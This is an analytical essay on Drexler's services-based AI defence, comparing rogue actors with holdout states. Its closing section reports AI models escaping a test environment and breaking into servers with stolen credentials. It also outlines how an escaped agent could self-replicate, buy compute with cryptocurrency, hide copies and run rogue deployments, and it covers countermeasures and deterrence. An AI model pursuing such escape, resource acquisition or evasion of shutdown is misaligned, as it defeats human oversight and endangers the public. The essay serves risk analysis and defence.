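# Holdout states and rogue actors as separate problems for a defence built on AI services

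## AI services, rogue agents and holdout states

A services-based defence would protect the world against dangerous AI agents by using AI tools that are not agents themselves. Governments would use powerful AI for surveillance, planning, design and protection. Each system would do a bounded task, and people would make the decisions. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed the idea in 2019 at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford.

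The defence relies on the defenders being much stronger than the threat. That is a fair assumption about a terrorist cell or an AI program that has escaped its owners, but a poor one about a state with a major military that decides to build its own autonomous agents. Such a state controls a large share of the world's resources, is not subject to any police force and can retaliate.

### Services and agents

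An AI service is an AI system that does a bounded task on request and pursues no open-ended goal of its own. In machine translation, the usual example, a user submits a text and the task ends when the system returns it in another language. Drexler (2019) points out in *Reframing Superintelligence* that excellent translation might require deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering. This knowledge need not lead the system to scheme, because developers who optimise it for quality and low cost push it to spend its computation on the text it is given.

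An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over time, choosing its own steps with little human direction. Drexler's example of a worrying one is a "money-maximizer", a highly adaptive system that somebody releases to make as much money as it can, without limit. A capable system with such a goal has reason to keep itself running, improve itself and acquire resources, since all of these help it earn more.

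Drexler concedes that no clear line separates AI services from agents. A self-driving car chooses its own steps, but only to reach an address a passenger gave it, and he counts such stable, task-focused agents among the services. He also warns that several services coupled together might behave like an agent that nobody designed. This complicates drafting a ban. A government could turn a service into an agent by widening its task and checking on it less often, and an inspector looking at the hardware would see no difference.

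Drexler calls his wider model comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. People discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task, have mostly pictured a single powerful agent. Drexler proposes that generality can come from a growing pool of services, including one that develops new services. In a talk published as EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he said that the C in CAIS plays the same role as the G in AGI, and that agents are useful products of the technology but not central to it. In this model, AI still speeds up AI research, because many specialised tools each automate part of the work, and no system has to rewrite itself. His later *Framework for a Hypercapable World* summarises the view as "Intelligence is a resource, not an entity." The same services would make dangerous agents easier to build, and Drexler thinks somebody is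 likely to build them unless others actively prevent it.

The model also includes a claim about incentives that matters a great deal for states. If an open-ended agent gives a military nothing that it could not get from a set of services, few states will hold out. Drexler takes roughly this view, arguing that military competition does not in itself call for self-directed agents because clients value getting the task done, and he includes disarming an opponent among the tasks. He adds that speed matters mostly in tactics, so commanders can leave fast reactions to machines and still choose strategy at a human pace.

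Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, are much less hopeful. They reject a voluntary halt to AI development, arguing that militaries want exactly the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking and autonomous operation. The two positions do not directly contradict each other, since a drone can operate autonomously within a bounded task, but they lead to very different guesses about how many states would accept limits.

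### Two kinds of opponent

A rogue agent is an AI agent that no lawful operator controls. A rogue actor is either a rogue agent or a small group of people who misuse AI, in both cases with a tiny share of the world's resources. A holdout state is a major military power that either refuses limits on autonomous agents or accepts them and secretly breaks them.

| | Rogue actor | Holdout state |
|---|---|---|
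| Share of world resources | Tiny | Large: armed forces, industry, data centres |
| Can defenders locate it? | Often not: people hide, and software can copy itself | Yes, though perhaps not what its computers are doing |
| Does anyone have authority over it? | Usually the government of the territory where it operates | No |
| Does it have interests that threats can reach? | Sometimes none | Many: territory, economy, the survival of its government |
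| Can it retaliate? | It can do harm, but seldom enough to make a government back off | Yes, in some cases with nuclear weapons |

A holdout state therefore differs from a rogue actor in more than scale. In two respects it is the easier opponent, because defenders know where it is and it has a great deal to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellite imagery would easily reveal undeclared data centres and any giant state project to build superintelligence. An escaped agent, by contrast, might spread copies of itself across scattered data centres and pay for them by theft. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this theft to that of North Korea, which has taken billions through cyber intrusions and stolen cryptocurrency.

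A state is easier to locate than a rogue actor, but a satellite picture of a data centre does not show whether the machines inside are used to answer customers' questions or to train a military agent. This is why Hendrycks and colleagues also want inspections.

### Policing, outmatching and deterrence

Policing means that an authority finds and stops a violator who cannot resist it. It assumes that the violator cannot retaliate on a scale that would make the arrest a mistake. It does not depend on the violator's motives, so an officer can intercept a bomb-maker whether or not the prospect of prison frightened him.

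Outmatching means holding so large an advantage in resources or skill that an attack fails. If an opponent holds a share *s* of the world's resources, everyone else together can outspend it by a ratio of (1 − *s*)/*s*, which falls quickly as *s* grows. The ratio is 999 to 1 against a rogue actor with a thousandth of the world's resources, but 4 to 1 against a state with a fifth of them. Reaching 4 to 1 would also require every other state to join in and spend on nothing else.

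A four-to-one advantage may not be enough for defenders where attack takes fewer resources than defence. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American programme to intercept nuclear missiles, which never produced an impermeable shield despite heavy investment.

Drexler distinguishes abilities that are enormous by present standards from what he calls superpowers, which an agent has only if its abilities substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined. A superintelligent rogue in a world already full of superintelligent services would have no superpowers. This is reassuring about rogues but less so about holdout states, because a major power would have agents as well as services of the same quality as the defenders'.

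Deterrence means preventing an act by making the actor expect to lose more than it gains. If the actor would gain *G* from the act and lose *C* if punished, and the probability of punishment is *p*, deterrence works when *pC* > *G*. If the punishment cannot harm anything the actor values, *C* is close to zero. Defenders must also know whom to punish, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI-assisted attacks may be harder to trace, which would lower *p*. An opponent's power to retaliate also lowers *p*, because a defender who fears retaliation may not carry out the threat.

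*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes separate approaches to states and rogue actors. It would deter states by threatening to sabotage their AI projects, which is meant to influence their intentions. For rogue actors, which it describes as less predictable, it proposes restricting capabilities instead, by keeping advanced chips and dangerous models out of their hands.

### Easy nukes and safe first strikes

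In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the same Oxford institute as Drexler, gave an early explanation of why holdout states and rogue actors need different remedies. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. The default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what almost everyone abhors. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate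 when their vital security is at stake. People's motives vary so widely that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He calls this a Type-1 vulnerability, meaning a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual alone makes devastation extremely likely. A technology that is harder to use can still qualify if it is more destructive. If a bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to build, most cities might survive, but if the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions, one success would be enough to cause devastation.

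Bostrom finds it plausible that the residual includes more than one person in a million, or over eight thousand people in a world of eight billion. The threat of punishment would not deter them even if they were certain to be caught. Changing minds would do little better, since he estimates that halving the residual might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows within several orders of magnitude how few people it would take to cause a catastrophe.

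That leaves preventive policing, meaning surveillance close enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an attack. Bostrom imagines everybody wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes suspicious cases to human officers, who decide how to respond. He estimates that covering the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. This frightening system is a services-based defence in the terms used above, because the software does a bounded task and people make the decisions.

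The scenario "safe first strike" needs no fanatics. Bostrom supposes that submarines had been easy to track, that one nuclear blast destroyed other warheads over a much wider area, and that missile launches were very hard to detect. Neither Cold War superpower could then have counted on striking back after an attack. Whoever fired first would have come through fairly unscathed, and fear of the other side might have been enough to start the war. He calls this a Type-2a vulnerability, in which powerful actors are able to devastate civilisation and have incentives to do it. AI is on his list of technologies that might produce one, next to biological weapons and swarms of killer drones. (His two remaining types cover harm that builds up from many small actions, as in a worse version of global warming, and sheer accident.)

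Domestic surveillance does not obviously help with threats from states. Bostrom thinks it could make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people. Changing attitudes is more promising with states than with individuals, because a shift in even a few powerful states could matter a great deal. Finland and Sweden, for example, would have little reason to fear a first strike from each other.

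His main remedy is global governance powerful enough to secure cooperation even from states with strong incentives to cheat or to refuse to sign. It could order every state to dismantle the weapon and inspect them for compliance, or keep an arsenal to use against anyone who defied it. Under the hypothesis, a single superpower dominant enough to impose a settlement would also suffice.

Bostrom explains the problem more convincingly than he solves it. He writes that the solution "becomes trivial" with effective global governance, but holdout states are a large part of the reason the world lacks such governance. His own historical evidence is discouraging, since decades of shared fear during the Cold War produced only limited nuclear disarmament. He also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and whether mass surveillance or a world government would be worth the risk of despotism.

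### Cases that blur the line

The small pariah state is the most familiar case that is hard to classify. Hendrycks and colleagues define rogue actors as "terrorist groups and small pariah states", which puts North Korea in the same category as Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring over 5,000. The grouping makes sense in terms of resources, because the great powers could outmatch either. But North Korea has a territory, a government that nobody can arrest, and nuclear weapons. Defenders can therefore treat it as a rogue actor when comparing productive capacity, but they should plan for retaliation as they would with a holdout state.

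Bostrom describes a state that refuses to monitor its own citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects their privacy. The state may be well governed and wish nobody harm. Yet if one malicious person could start a pandemic that kills billions, the refusal gives that person a haven, and Bostrom likens the country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. The threat comes from a rogue actor, but other states would need some leverage over the government before anyone could police that person.

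One kind of threat can also turn into the other during a crisis. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that a state racing for superiority might lose control of its own AI and endanger every other state. Other states would then face a rogue agent running on a major power's hardware, behind its air defences, and that power's government might deny that anything was wrong.

### Three possible outcomes

A defence built on AI services could turn out in three ways if some states hold out. In one, it survives. This would require either that services protect their users so well that a rival state gains little from using agents, or that the rival finds services just as useful and chooses to stay within the limits.

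A defence built on AI services might need to exempt named states, letting them keep what everyone else must give up. The defence would still work against rogue actors, but the exempt states would have to restrain one another by some other means, most likely deterrence.

Building such a defence might instead start an arms race through the security dilemma, in which one state's measures for its own safety make others less safe and so provoke them to arm. Drexler acknowledges that nominally defensive systems have offensive potential. A rival state could see a surveillance network and a fleet of interceptors built to catch rogue agents as preparation for a first strike. He hopes that defences can be designed to avoid this, but he leaves open how the interests of powerful states would align enough for them to build such defences together.

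## Drexler's 2019 plan for defending a world of AI services

Section 32 of *Reframing Superintelligence* explains how a world of AI services could defend itself. Drexler thinks a world that already had superintelligent services could prepare for superintelligent agents, meaning agents far more capable than any human, and then coexist with them. The defences should hold whatever the agents want, so nobody would have to give the agents good values first. People writing about AI risk had often assumed that a superintelligent agent could take over the world by force if its goals clashed with human ones.

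Drexler starts from existing arrangements. Neighbourhoods rely on police and self-defence, and states rely on intelligence agencies, arms control and defensive weapons. His four-step plan would do the same jobs with much better tools.

### The four steps

Suppose a rogue agent has made some money online and wants to spend it on building attack drones in a rented factory.

The first step happens long before that, when AI services hold design contests. A red team looks for ways to attack and a blue team looks for ways to stop each attack, until the blue team can block everything the red team finds by a wide margin. The contests can run in simulation, and Drexler suggests making the simulated physics favour the attackers, so that a defence that works there should also work in reality. He also suggests giving the defenders far more equipment and computing power, because real defenders could afford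 them. He wants the search to cover nearly every possible technology, at least as a design. By the time the rogue agent thinks of its drone factory, the defenders should have countermeasures to that plan and to many better ones. The obvious weakness is that the red team could miss an attack.

In the second step, the defenders build and deploy the winning designs before anyone needs them. Drexler links this to what Bostrom calls differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The rogue agent starts with only money and has to buy or steal everything else while the interceptors are already running.

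The third step is continuous surveillance of physical things, which has to put a reliable upper limit on the physical damage each untrusted actor could do. Inspectors need to know how many motors, how much explosive and how much factory time an actor could have obtained, and whether that would be enough for any of the attacks the red team found. This cleverly avoids having to read a superintelligent agent's code or guess its intentions, because a drone factory needs deliveries and electricity whatever its owner is thinking. Drexler adds that the limits should not be excessively cautious, because inspectors who assumed the worst about every actor would have to interfere with all of them.

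The fourth step is to act on what the surveillance finds. Crude security measures might require forceful intervention or strict limits on the physical resources people can have. Drexler expects well-designed measures to be milder and to take account of what people will accept in each situation. In the example, the security services might delay one shipment of parts, or close the factory before any drones fly.

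In *Book Review*, Scott Alexander (2019) describes much the same scheme as a set of separate services. Anomaly detectors flag a rogue agent that is causing trouble, strategic planners plan how to remove it, and military research systems design the weapons to fight it.

The four steps mostly concern physical force. On hacking, Drexler notes that some practical operating systems already have mathematical proofs of security, and he infers that a superintelligent hacker could not break into every system. That seems right, but a proof covers only the properties somebody wrote down, and it won't help if the hacker talks an employee into handing over a password.

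### Why the defenders should have the advantage

The plan depends on AI services arriving before dangerous agents do. Drexler expects this because developers can first use the techniques that could produce such an agent to make ordinary AI products. In section 33 he adds that many organisations do AI research, so the world's combined AI capacity will greatly exceed that of any single system. He thinks that if one AI is confined in a box, most of the world's AI will be outside it, including systems of similar ability that can check and compete with one another. Discussions of AI safety had often pictured only humans outside the box.

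This is why a rogue in a prepared world would have no superpowers. Bostrom's candidates for superpowers include hacking, strategic planning and social manipulation, and by his definition only one agent at a time can have a given superpower. A state might still get that far ahead. Drexler accepts that automated AI research could put the leader of a development race well ahead of second place, and that the leader could then gain a decisive strategic advantage.

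In section 29 Drexler goes further and writes that, in "a range of" possible conflicts, the defenders' systems could have "arbitrarily large advantages" in resources for planning, gathering intelligence, deploying equipment and responding to threats. A designer can choose any ratio of resources in a simulation. The defenders' real advantage could be enormous against a rogue with a rented factory, but against a state with its own data centres, arms industry and AI services, it depends on what that state has built. Drexler also says that civilisation could mobilise "literally astronomical" resources for its security, but a rival power could mobilise them too.

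In Section 27, Drexler argues that people can leave fast tactics to machines and keep control of strategy without giving up much. He accepts that a military that won't let machines launch defensive missiles may lose. But American planners have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, and it still provides for an overwhelming counterstrike at short notice. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can scan them and choose by instinct.

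Drexler gave a military example in his 2018 talk. A commander would tell the planning services how much civilian harm and damage to international opinion to accept for a given effect on enemy forces. The services would return several good plans within those limits, and the commander would choose one.

Having a human approve the general policy in advance and letting machines handle each drone factory works well for catching rogues. It is less clear that this approach works between two well-matched militaries. Drexler expects surprises that require a superhumanly fast change of strategy to be rare, especially when leaders have had superintelligent advice. But an enemy with equally good advice would try to create such surprises. For extraordinary circumstances, he suggests that human-approved strategies could allow machines great flexibility. The more flexibility a government grants, the closer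 its services come to being an autonomous agent, and a rival cannot easily find out how much the government has granted.

### Preparing while a rival watches

Drexler titles one part of the plan "Unopposed preparation enables strong defensive capabilities". The text under that title discusses how many resources the defenders could gather. He expects "civilizations as a whole" to pursue aims that are useful for almost any purpose, including security. He doesn't explain why nobody would oppose the preparation. Rogue agents need no explanation because they can't object before they exist, but a nuclear-armed state would spend years watching the preparations through satellites and spies, and could oppose them.

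The second step would set off the security dilemma for that state, because interceptors that can stop a rogue's missiles may well be able to stop a state's missiles too. The government can count on its nuclear deterrent today but perhaps not in five years. It might build a similar system, try to sabotage the one its rivals are building, or threaten war while the threat is still credible. It could do any of this without wanting an autonomous agent of its own or wanting to harm anyone.

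Drexler makes nearly the same argument against some people's hope that a single, extremely powerful agent with good values would take control of the world and run it well. He objects that taking control, openly or by stealth, would be difficult without provoking powerful actors into effective pre-emptive opposition. A security system strong enough to restrain everybody would give those actors a similar reason to strike early. He could reply that his system would only block attacks and would leave people to govern themselves. This is a real difference, but it would reassure rivals only if they could verify it.

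In a later online exchange, Drexler put the premise more strongly, saying that the defence moves first, can gather as many physical resources as it likes in advance, and can restrict what future adversaries get. None of this holds against an existing military power, which has already made many moves. Restricting its resources would mean a blockade or a war.

### Limits on a nuclear power

For a nuclear-armed state, the third step produces an upper limit that is far too high, because everyone already knows that the state can destroy cities. Even with perfect inspections, the defenders would face an opponent that the fourth step cannot safely stop.

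Surveillance might also make war more likely. Nuclear powers keep missile submarines at sea because an enemy that can't find them can't destroy them in a first strike. Inspectors could count the submarines in port without learning where they patrol, and that might be enough for a carefully designed system. But Drexler calls for continuous surveillance good enough to set reliable limits on physical capabilities, which would be hard to build without also producing information useful for targeting. The result could be Bostrom's "safe first strike", in which neither side can count on being able to retaliate. Even a government with no interest in autonomous agents would therefore have a good reason to keep the inspectors out.

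Monitoring physical equipment also misses the most important change in a holdout state, because the government could put an autonomous agent in charge of drones and data centres it already owns without buying any new parts. Drexler can ignore what software a rogue actor is running as long as the actor has too little equipment to do much damage, but a major military already has enough.

The security services are also supposed to be impartial, but Drexler does not say who would run them. A police force can be impartial between two quarrelling neighbours because it answers to neither of them, but nobody is in that position between the United States and China. Drexler also expects senior officials to keep control of strategy, which makes the problem worse because the security services would then answer to the officials of a particular country or alliance. A rival would have to trust those officials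 and their successors as well as the machines.

The defenders could try to solve this by having the services enforce fixed rules whoever is in office. But that would give up some of the human control that is supposed to keep a services-based defence from turning into an agent. Alternatively, rival governments could run the services jointly. It might help to divide complementary AI capabilities among several organisations so that they depend on one another and can see what the others are doing. Drexler mentions this in section 34 as a general possibility but does not work it out for rival states.

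### The questions Drexler sets aside

Before describing the four steps, Drexler explicitly sets aside questions about what people want, how they see one another and what they would actually do. He also mentions the security dilemma, and leaves open how powerful actors would come to agree on such defences. So he argues that a certain state of the world would be stable once it existed, but says much less about how to reach it. This gap may not matter much for rogue agents, because they, unlike great powers, have no say in whether the world gets there.

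Drexler addressed states more directly in the 2018 talk, when an audience member asked whether one could take over the world using AI services alone. "Maybe so," he answered, adding that it would obviously be very risky when others had comparable technology. Earlier he had said that anyone trying to take over the world would have to overthrow the government of China, probably at the first attempt, without knowing what surveillance or AI China had. He thought an intelligent planning system would advise against it.

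This is quite a good deterrence argument, but it works because China is strong enough to hit back, which is also why nobody could police China if it refused limits on autonomous agents. Drexler can't rely on both deterrence and enforcement against every great power, because defenders strong enough to enforce those limits would also be strong enough to attempt the conquest that he expects China's strength to discourage.

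Drexler comes closest to an answer in the same talk. He expects advanced AI to expand production so much that nearly everyone could be far better off, if people share the gains well. He wants a future that the government of China, today's billionaires and the rural poor of Africa would all prefer to the present, and he says openly that the aim is to avoid serious opposition. If that worked, the likely opponents might not oppose the preparation because they would have a stake in it.

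Sharing wealth would surely help, since a government that expects to prosper has more to lose from war. But governments also care about how strong they are compared with their rivals. If every country became ten times richer, their relative strength would stay the same, and they might fear each other as much as before. Drexler recognised a similar concern among billionaires, who he thought might oppose a plan that lowered their relative position. In the same talk he named instability as the greatest AI threat of the following 10 to 20 years, and his examples included an arms race that leads to nuclear war. From 2024 on, he addressed the problem directly with proposals for verified defence between great powers.

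### Readers on military competition

Early readers paid more attention to whether AI services could match agents than to the defence plan. Rohin Shah, who summarised Drexler's report in January 2019, focused on the earlier chapters because they seemed more important for understanding the basic model.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (12 January 2019), published after several conversations with Drexler, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that making each service less powerful would make it easier to keep safe, but would also make it harder to combine many services into something that can compete with a unified agent. Ngo also expected competition to push humans out of the process. A company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on the strategy that one AI suggests or on how another AI carries it out. It might then give the combined system an unbounded goal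 such as maximising shareholder value.

According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. That is a significant concession, because in section 27 Drexler expects senior decision makers to hold on to their authority. Perhaps most would, but if one military handed over control and benefited, the others would be under pressure to follow. Ngo also thought that unified agents would eventually overtake a system of services, because they would have a more efficient internal structure and work harder at improving themselves. He didn't want to rely on global coordination to stop people from building them, because he thought humans are generally bad at it.

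In August 2019 Alexander observed that Drexler worries about misuse by criminals and enemy militaries but gives it little space. Alexander guessed that Drexler hopes the usual processes, or well-meaning people with their own services, will handle it. Alexander also wondered how a service would plan a defence against nuclear attack, since there are few past examples to learn from. Drexler answers that such a system would need broad knowledge and the ability to learn quickly, but could still be a service. Alexander expected people to build agents eventually anyway because agents would be more effective, and did not understand why Drexler disagreed. Drexler disagrees at least partly because of the argument about excellent options, which assumes that waiting for a human to choose does little harm.

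Another reader challenged the assumption that the great powers would have comparable AI. If the United States discovered a much more efficient kind of hardware for neural networks and kept it secret, rivals might steal the software built for it but couldn't run it. The United States could then use its AI services aggressively with much less fear of the consequences. The same reader pointed out that even comparable AI might not be enough. If the planning services on both sides reported that whoever moved first was certain to win, each side would have a strong reason to move. Drexler's remark about the government of China doesn't address these cases, because it assumes an attack would very likely fail.

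Readers returned to the subject in 2023. One of them listed five ways to fight a war against rogue AIs:

1. Use conventional weapons.
2. Use advanced AI only to manufacture large numbers of weapons with limited intelligence on board.
3. Use it to analyse data and guide smarter weapons.
4. Use it throughout the military, in clearly separated roles.
5. Hand the whole war to a single system that modifies itself.

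This reader thought the last two were vastly different. A system that keeps modifying itself can't pass an ordinary acceptance test, because the army would not be using the version it had tested. Nobody would try the last option unless they were already losing.

Another reader replied that a military would have to prepare the last option as a deterrent. A rival that automated slightly more could observe, decide and act faster, so each side would need to match the other until both had automated everything. A third argument was that self-modification is irrelevant, and that a unified agent would win by reacting faster and coordinating better across fronts. Someone else doubted that officers want the cleverest possible machine, and expected them to prefer cheap drones that factories can mass-produce.

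The case for full automation depends on how much advantage the last bit of automation gives. If most of that advantage comes from tactical speed, as Drexler expects, a military can automate its missile defences and keep human generals in command. If it comes from coordinating a whole campaign without waiting for people, human control is a bigger disadvantage than he thinks. In either case, the thought that only a losing side would risk full automation is not very reassuring, because some states do lose wars, and one with nuclear weapons could be very hard to stop at that point.

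### What changed in 2023

Drexler restated his approach in February 2023 in *The Open Agency Model*, which recommends "open agencies" over opaque, unitary agents for consequential tasks. In an open agency, people provide guidance and delegate planning and implementation to AI systems. This is recognisably the 2019 model, with more emphasis on how the parts fit together.

Later that year he reconsidered the 2019 report in light of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. He stood by the general model and still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents would be more valuable or safer than services. But he had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, and one language model could translate, write software and do much else. He conceded that this weakened his earlier argument that a single general agent would be too complicated to build, and that general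 agents now seemed easier to achieve than he had thought.

He also expected the main threat to come from people acting out of irresponsibility, malice or a desire for power, a description that fits some governments as well as terrorists. But his review skipped sections 26 to 37, which he considered either outside its focus or too broad and forward-looking to summarise, so he neither reaffirmed nor revised the defence plan or the argument that military competition gives leaders little reason to hand strategy over to machines.

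## A rogue AI on the open internet

Drexler's four steps are especially well suited to countering a rogue agent running on stolen or rented computers. Such an agent became easier to picture in July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of a closed test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. Vishal Misra, a professor of computing, was less alarmed. He told Ortutay that the agents had done what their training taught them to do, and that the security of the test environments was extremely lax.

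An AI that breaks out of a test is still some way from running independently. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes two types that have happened, breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of containment, from two that remain hypothetical, full escape and insider infiltration. A services-based defence has to be ready for full escape, where the agent keeps running somewhere its developer can't switch it off.

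### Computing power, money and concealment

An escaped agent needs computers to run on. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) points out that today's agents depend on computing power supplied by a human operator, who can stop them by cutting it off. That would change if an agent could earn money online, pay its own bills and copy itself across several cloud companies. Cryptocurrency would help because, according to *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025), it is so easy to exchange for goods and services that being able to acquire it is virtually the same as being able to acquire resources. Some tests of self-replication therefore check whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet.

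Computing power is probably the best place for defenders to act. A large model needs specialised chips, which are mostly in data centres, and cloud companies can check who is renting them. Stolen computing power is harder to deal with because the owner may not notice the theft, but better security makes stealing it more difficult. Exchanges and payment companies can freeze suspicious funds. Concealment is harder to counter directly, though companies can share signs of an intrusion so that finding a copy in one network helps expose copies in others. AI services could help with all of these bounded tasks.

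Defenders can reduce the number of copies of the agent without finding them all at once. Suppose that each month the copies earn or steal enough to add a fraction *g* to their number, and that defenders then shut down a fraction *d* of the total. The number of copies is multiplied by (1 + *g*)(1 − *d*) each month, so it falls whenever *d* is greater than *g*/(1 + *g*). Defenders need to shut down more than half of the copies each month if the number would otherwise double, but just over 9 per cent is enough if it would otherwise grow by a tenth.

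Police forces contain ordinary cybercrime in roughly this way. Large networks of hijacked computers have lasted for years despite attempts to shut them down, without overrunning the internet. Containment would be much less reassuring if a single surviving copy could help somebody start a pandemic, as in Bostrom's worst cases. It would also fail if the agent learned quickly enough to keep raising *g* while the defenders' methods did not improve.

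### How close AI systems are

The evidence on self-replication is mixed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies from 2025 and judges that one, by Pan and colleagues, provides weak evidence that models can replicate on their own, although it did not demonstrate the whole process. In the other, Black and colleagues tested many of the separate tasks that replication requires and found that models fell short. Neither team showed an agent sustaining itself without human help while it acquired resources, avoided detection and expanded.

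Newer work is more worrying. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that models did both in tests, and warns that even people with few resources may soon be able to deliberately release self-replicating agents. But these tests do not show that an agent could survive for months while companies and governments hunted it.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has studied an earlier stage of the problem by examining the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. An agent that stays on its developer's machines does not need to earn money, because the developer already pays for the electricity,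 but the developer can turn those machines off once it notices the deployment.

### RAND's study of emergency measures

If an agent spread around the world, governments would have few good emergency measures. Vermeer (2025) examined three possible measures in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. Vermeer assumed that the AI had spread globally or soon would, and that it posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. This kind of scenario draws partly on a 2024 METR analysis by Clymer, Wijk and Barnes of rogue replication, in which an AI copies itself across the internet and coordinates the copies.

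Vermeer chose measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. For each one, Vermeer lists what would have to be true for it to work and considers how likely that is. The study includes no tests of the measures and leaves out local ones, such as cutting power to a data centre.

The United States would explode nuclear warheads in space, producing electromagnetic pulses that induce high voltages in electronics on the ground. At its peak, the field could induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field tenfold, and large computing facilities may have similar protection. Each explosion would also produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the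 atmosphere to recover.

An electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear detonation could cut off bystanders' electricity and telecommunications and disable their computers, including those needed to fight the AI. The detonation would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option, but the case against it seems stronger than that.

Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet. One is for the biggest network companies to withdraw the routes that carry traffic between networks, but the United States would need control of nearly all of these companies, and most are probably based abroad. Another is for the United States to shut down the root servers of the domain name system, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. That might be more feasible, since nine of the 12 organisations that run the servers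 have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But stored copies of the directory would keep many services working for about a day, and a capable AI might not need the directory.

Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still, because it has more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned submarine cables, as well as satellites and private links. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some routes would survive. Any shutdown would also disrupt banks, emergency services, traffic control and industry. At best, the shutdown would contain the agent, and people would then have to remove the agent without the internet to coordinate.

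One kind of counter-AI, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. The computers' innocent owners would lose that processing power too. A kill switch would let people clean up afterwards, but Vermeer treats it as optional because the rogue might find it and use it. The other kind is a "hunter/killer AI" that would find the rogue and delete it.

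Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other measures and would do less damage to infrastructure, but they are highly speculative. A hunter AI that remains under human control might be too constrained to beat a rogue AI without such limits, while one as independent as the rogue might go rogue itself.

This is a serious problem for a services-based defence, which is supposed to work without autonomous agents. Vermeer mentions that the hunter could have whole data centres while the rogue might have to gather computing power from scattered devices, an advantage that could solve the problem. Drexler similarly expects the rest of civilisation to outmatch any single agent. Relying on this advantage is reasonable if the hunter can search quickly and leave the decision to delete to people, but less so if it has to win long fights inside other people's networks, acting faster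 than anyone can approve each move.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not offer an effective solution, so prevention and planning matter most. This doesn't refute Drexler, because Vermeer considers what one country could do in a hurry, whereas Drexler wants defences in place beforehand. But it suggests that a government that skips preparation can't make up for it later with more force.

### Threats against an agent

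Three researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, doubt that defenders could deter a rogue agent with threats instead of catching it. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) write that deterrence needs an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh the consequences and change its behaviour to avoid punishment. They think a powerful, self-preserving AI is unlikely to have those incentives or make decisions that way. If it can copy itself and secure its own computing power or energy, sanctions, lawsuits and even military force may have little effect.

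The argument is strongest on punishment, because destroying one of the agent's copies may do it little harm. It is weaker on the agent's ability to respond to threats. An AI that can plan a long campaign of theft can presumably work out what might stop it. Generous and colleagues also describe the AI as self-preserving, so defenders who could credibly threaten all its copies would have some leverage.

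They do not discuss a further difficulty. The condition for deterrence, *pC* > *G*, assumes that nobody punishes an actor who behaves well, but defenders mean to shut down every rogue agent they find, whatever it does. If *q* is the chance that they destroy an agent that stays quiet, only the extra risk from attacking can deter it, and the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*C* > *G*. If an agent has a 90 per cent chance of being destroyed when it attacks and an 80 per cent chance when it doesn't, attacking adds only a ninth as much expected loss as it would if defenders left quiet agents alone.

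Defenders could lower *q* by promising to tolerate an agent that caused no harm, but they would have to give up policing it, and the agent might not believe them. By contrast, a holdout state's rivals usually do leave it alone when it doesn't attack, so a threat against it can have its full deterrent effect.

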